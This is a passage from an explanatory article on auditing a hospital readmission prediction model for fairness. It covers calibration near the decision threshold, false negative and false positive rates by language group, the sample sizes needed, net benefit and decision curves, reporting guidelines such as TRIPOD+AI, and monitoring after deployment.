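The table doesn't show what causes the gap. Different base rates cannot explain it, because a fifth of each group returned. The developers therefore look at patients who scored between 0.15 and 0.25. Among English speakers, 104 of 532 (20%) returned, as the scores predicted. Among interpreter patients, 33 of 102 (32%, interval 24% to 42%) returned, so their scores are too low.

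Cabitza and colleagues recommend checking calibration near the threshold as well as overall, since errors near the threshold can change decisions. A patient whose score should be 0.95 but is 0.85 gets a visit either way if the threshold is below both. An overall figure can also hide errors, because a model may overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and these errors can cancel out.

In this case the model halves the odds for interpreter patients. A true risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes odds of 1 to 8 and a score of 0.11. This may happen because the model relies on the number of earlier hospital visits, and interpreter patients made fewer visits for the same illness. The hospital could refit the model with better information or double that group's predicted odds. Doubling them would bring both groups' error rates to about 23% without changing either AUC. The hospital would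 then need new test data, because it used the old set to design the repair.

A calibration check cannot replace the table, though. Groups G and H in the earlier example had exact scores and equal AUCs, yet their FNRs at a threshold of 0.5 were 13% and 50%. If the hospital had found good calibration but a similar gap, it would have had to check whether the groups had different base rates or the signal was weaker in one of them, and then decide whether the gap was acceptable.

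### How many thresholds?

Since the doctors disagree about costs, and a budget cut could raise the threshold later, the developers repeat the table across the range:

| Threshold | FNR, English speakers | FNR, interpreter patients | FPR, English speakers | FPR, interpreter patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 21% | 43% | 26% |
| 0.15 | 17% | 31% | 31% | 17% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 40% | 23% | 11% |
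| 0.25 | 30% | 47% | 18% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 36% | 54% | 14% | 6% |

The FNR gap is well over 5 points at all five thresholds. If it had been small at all five, could it still have been large somewhere between them?

The result of Vogel and colleagues mentioned earlier puts a limit on it. As in their training method, the check points for FPR are the thresholds that flag set shares of a reference group's negatives, say 15%, 20% and 25%. Let ε be the largest gap at these points and h the widest spacing between them. Suppose also that the density of scores, meaning how thickly people are spread along the scale, always lies between b and B in every group. Then the gap between the points is at most

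ε + h × (B + b)/(2b).

If the highest density is at most three times the lowest, the multiplier of h is 2. If the gaps at the grid points are at most 2 points, the gap anywhere between them is at most 12 points when the grid spacing is 5 points, and at most 4 when the spacing is 1 point. When scores thin out towards the ends of the scale, as they do in a bell-shaped distribution, b is close to zero and the formula gives almost no guarantee.

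A simpler argument gives a tighter limit without assuming smoothness. Raising a threshold can never raise an FPR, so between two neighbouring check points each group's FPR must lie between its values at those points, and the gap can be at most ε + h. In the example, this limit is 7 points instead of 12. It is never looser than the formula's limit, because B cannot be smaller than b.

This limit determines how many thresholds to check. If the FPR gap is at most 2 points at every threshold checked, it stays within 5 points between them as long as the English speakers' FPR changes by no more than 3 points from one threshold to the next. Their FPR runs from 14% to 43% over the plausible range, so 11 thresholds are enough. A similar grid for the FNR needs about 10 more. Developers with a finished model and a test set can just as easily calculate the gap at every score in the range, so the limit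 matters most to those who train a model to meet conditions at a few thresholds.

Both limits concern the true rates, which a test set only estimates. The more thresholds the developers inspect, the more likely it is that one looks good or bad by chance. A standard statistical bound accounts for this. With 95% confidence, a group's estimated FPR is within 1.36/√n of its true FPR at every threshold at once, where n is the number of negatives in the group. For the 800 interpreter patients who did not return, that is about 5 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 if only the threshold of 0.2 is checked.

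### The cost in data

An FNR depends only on the actual positives, and most groups have few of them. Suppose that a model misses 30% of a group's positives in the test set:

| Positives in the group | Missed | 95% interval for the FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% |
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 350 | 105 | 25% to 35% |
| 1,600 | 480 | 28% to 32% |

Comparing two groups takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true rates p₁ and p₂, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs roughly

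7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

positives. For FNRs of 30% and 40% this comes to about 350 in each group. If a fifth of patients are positive, that means 1,750 patients per group, and if one in fifty is, 17,500. The older rules of thumb that Van Calster and colleagues cite, at least 100 to 200 events for a whole validation study, fall well short of this.

Showing that a gap is small takes even more data. If both groups truly have an FNR of 25%, each needs about 1,600 positives for an 80% chance that the whole interval for the gap lies within 5 points of zero. The hospital's 200 positives among interpreter patients were enough to reveal a gap of 17 points, but with those data even a model with equal FNRs could have received no better than "undecided" on the first limit.

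### Groups that are too small

The autism study shows how small the samples can become when FPR is calculated separately for each group. Of the 213 children in its validation set, only 41 were not autistic. The set included 61 White, 64 Black and 38 Hispanic children, so if the proportion was similar in each group, each FPR was based on about a dozen children or fewer. One more false positive among 12 children changes the rate by 8 points, nearly the full 10-point tolerance. Kaat and colleagues report that false positives were rare but more common in advantaged groups, and that the algorithm may therefore under-diagnose children from minorities. With so few children, this finding is a reason to collect more data before acting on it.

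*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes this as the point where the uncertainty exceeds the disparity. It proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. The hospital's FNR gap is 17 points, with an interval from 9 to 24, so that part is 9 points. This measure is useful for ranking or training models, since it stops developers from correcting noise. It is dangerous as a test for approval, because smaller groups would make it easier to pass. If the hospital had only 20 positives among its interpreter patients and missed 8 of them, the gap would still be 17 points, but the interval would run from −5 to 39 and the measure would be zero.

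For a small group, the hospital should therefore report the counts and the interval, and record the result as "undecided". It can then pool several years of records, or add records from other hospitals that use the same model, if it has reason to think that the patients and record-keeping are similar. It can also follow up extra patients from that group. Merging the group with others to get a larger sample would give a precise estimate for the combined population, but that estimate may hide a problem in the small group.

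Errors on the more common outcome can also give an early warning, because scores that are too low for a group reduce its FPR as well as raising its FNR. If the hospital had only 100 interpreter patients, 80 of whom did not return, it would expect about 9 false positives. Their FPR would then be 12 points below the English speakers', with an interval from 5 to 19 points. A group of that size would be too small to show a gap in FNR.

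### Net benefit and decision curves

Error rates do not show whether a model is worth using at all. Net benefit, the measure used in the colorectal cancer study, does. For a threshold of t, the formula is

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)]/everybody.

At a threshold of 0.2, four needless visits cancel one useful visit in the net benefit. A *decision curve* plots the model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside the net benefit of flagging nobody, which is always zero, and of flagging everybody. The model is worth using where its curve is above both. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the net benefit at a threshold of 10% is (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.443. Treating every tumour as malignant would score 0.428, so the model gains the equivalent of 14 more cancers found per 1,000 women, with no extra unnecessary operations.

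In the hospital's case, net benefit barely reveals the harm to interpreter patients. It is 0.107 for English speakers and 0.097 for interpreter patients, while flagging everybody scores zero in both groups, so the model is clearly useful for each. For every 1,000 patients, the model finds 34 fewer returning patients in the interpreter group than among English speakers, but it also sends about 95 fewer needless visits. Net benefit here counts four needless visits as equal to one missed patient, so the reduction in visits offsets 24 of the 34. That accounting is sound for a hospital deciding whether to use the model, but it doesn't help the patients the model missed.

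Net benefit can also differ between groups with equal error rates. If the English speakers' TPR and FPR applied to a group in which only 10% of patients return, the net benefit would fall from 0.107 to 0.025. A decision curve for each group is still worth drawing, because it shows whether that group is better off with the model than without it. In the colorectal cancer study, Hispanic patients were not better off with the model.

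Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, make a different objection. Under the ordinary formula, a policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, although it does most harm where the disease is most common. Their *subgroup net benefit* adds the starting point:

subgroup net benefit = share of the group without the disease + λ × net benefit,

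where λ is the proportion of cases that the treatment prevents. They tried it on models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years, using 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large research cohort. The threshold was 15%, and they took λ as 0.58 from an existing prevention programme. The results are per 10,000 people:

| Ethnic group | Nobody treated | Using a model that includes ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
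| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |

Every group gained, and the gap between the Asian and White groups narrowed from 421 to 373. A model without ethnicity underestimated the risk of Asian participants and was worth 32 less to them. Most of the remaining gap reflects differences in how common diabetes is rather than the model's errors, so the measure tracks inequality in health more than inequality in errors. A narrower gap is also not always an improvement. Referring a random 5% of people to the programme would have narrowed it by 25, but only by leaving both groups worse off.

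### What current guidance requires

Developers of medical models have more guidance than most. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test prediction models. Van Calster and colleagues published the final version of their recommendations as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). With the review by Matos and colleagues and the editorial by Cabitza and colleagues, these four publications cover nearly every step of the hospital's audit, but none requires each group's FPR and FNR at a stated threshold.

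| Guidance | What it asks about thresholds | What it asks about groups | Error rates by group at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Explain how any threshold was chosen | Report performance in key groups, with intervals | Not specified |
| Van Calster and colleagues | Derive it from costs; report net benefit over a range | Calibration plots by group are one option | Optional extra |
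| Cabitza and colleagues | State the trade-offs; check calibration and net benefit near it | Test robustness across groups | Not specified |
| Matos and colleagues | Avoid arbitrary thresholds | Compare AUCs together with calibration; use subgroup net benefit where the clinical case is clear | "Use with caution" |

A paper could satisfy TRIPOD+AI by explaining its threshold in one paragraph and listing each group's AUC, with an interval, in another. The checklist covers what researchers should report and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. *PROBAST+AI*, a companion tool by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), is used to assess a study's quality and risk of bias.

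Matos and colleagues examined 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers and are cautious about error rates, partly because many researchers pick a threshold with no clinical rationale. Error rates are also "improper" measures, meaning a model with wrong probabilities can score better on them than one with the right probabilities. For example, a model that gives everybody a risk of 100% has a perfect true positive rate. Matos and colleagues also advise against equalized odds altogether because it merges two rates that should stay separate.

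These are good arguments against choosing a model by its error rates, or against publishing one rate at a threshold of 0.5 that nobody will use. They are much weaker against reporting both rates at the threshold a hospital will use, and Matos and colleagues accept that the two together can be informative when the threshold is under review. Their preferred pair, group AUCs and calibration, would have caught the hospital's faulty scores through calibration but would not have flagged groups G and H. Cabitza and colleagues add that sensitivity and specificity vary between settings, which is a reason to measure them where the model will run.

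The agreement among these documents is also less independent than it looks, since Ben Van Calster and Gary Collins are authors of three of the four.

### After release

The hospital needs to keep checking the model after deployment, because patients, record-keeping and treatment change. Matos and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used data from 2013 to build models that predict complications in American veterans after surgery, then tracked the models for ten years. For pneumonia, the gap in accuracy between Black and White patients grew over time, a pattern known as fairness drift.

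Selection rates by group need no outcomes, so the hospital can monitor them from the first week. Error rates take longer, and they become harder to interpret because the visits change who returns. If visits prevent three in ten readmissions among flagged patients, the patients whose readmissions were prevented count as false positives. The English speakers' measured FNR would then rise from 23% to 30%, although the model had not changed. Visits do not affect unflagged patients, so their outcomes are a cleaner signal. In the test data, 7% of unflagged English speakers and 10% of unflagged interpreter patients returned.

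Good performance figures after release can also mislead. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well or stay well calibrated. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, and those patients do badly without it, the predictions come true. An error table computed on such data would show low error rates for the group the model harmed most.

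### Do such checks change outcomes?

There is little direct evidence that these checks improve outcomes for the people being scored. No trial appears to have compared outcomes for patients, defendants or students under a model audited by group at its threshold with outcomes under an unaudited model. The projections by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assume that the prevention programme works as well in practice as in the study that tested it. PATTERN offers somewhat more direct evidence, since the FPR for men fell after its threshold moved, but that doesn't show whether outcomes for prisoners changed.

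Guidelines do not guarantee that anyone runs the checks. The first TRIPOD checklist appeared in 2015, but *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a 2021 review of cancer models, concluded that reporting still needed to improve. Even when a check finds a gap, there may not be a useful remedy. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a 2022 study led by Pfohl, in which building fairness goals into a medical model's training typically brought no greater net benefit. That study recommended training the model normally and adjusting its thresholds afterwards.

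The hospital's audit needs one table from data the developers already hold, and it shows before the first visit that the model would miss two in five of the interpreter patients who return.
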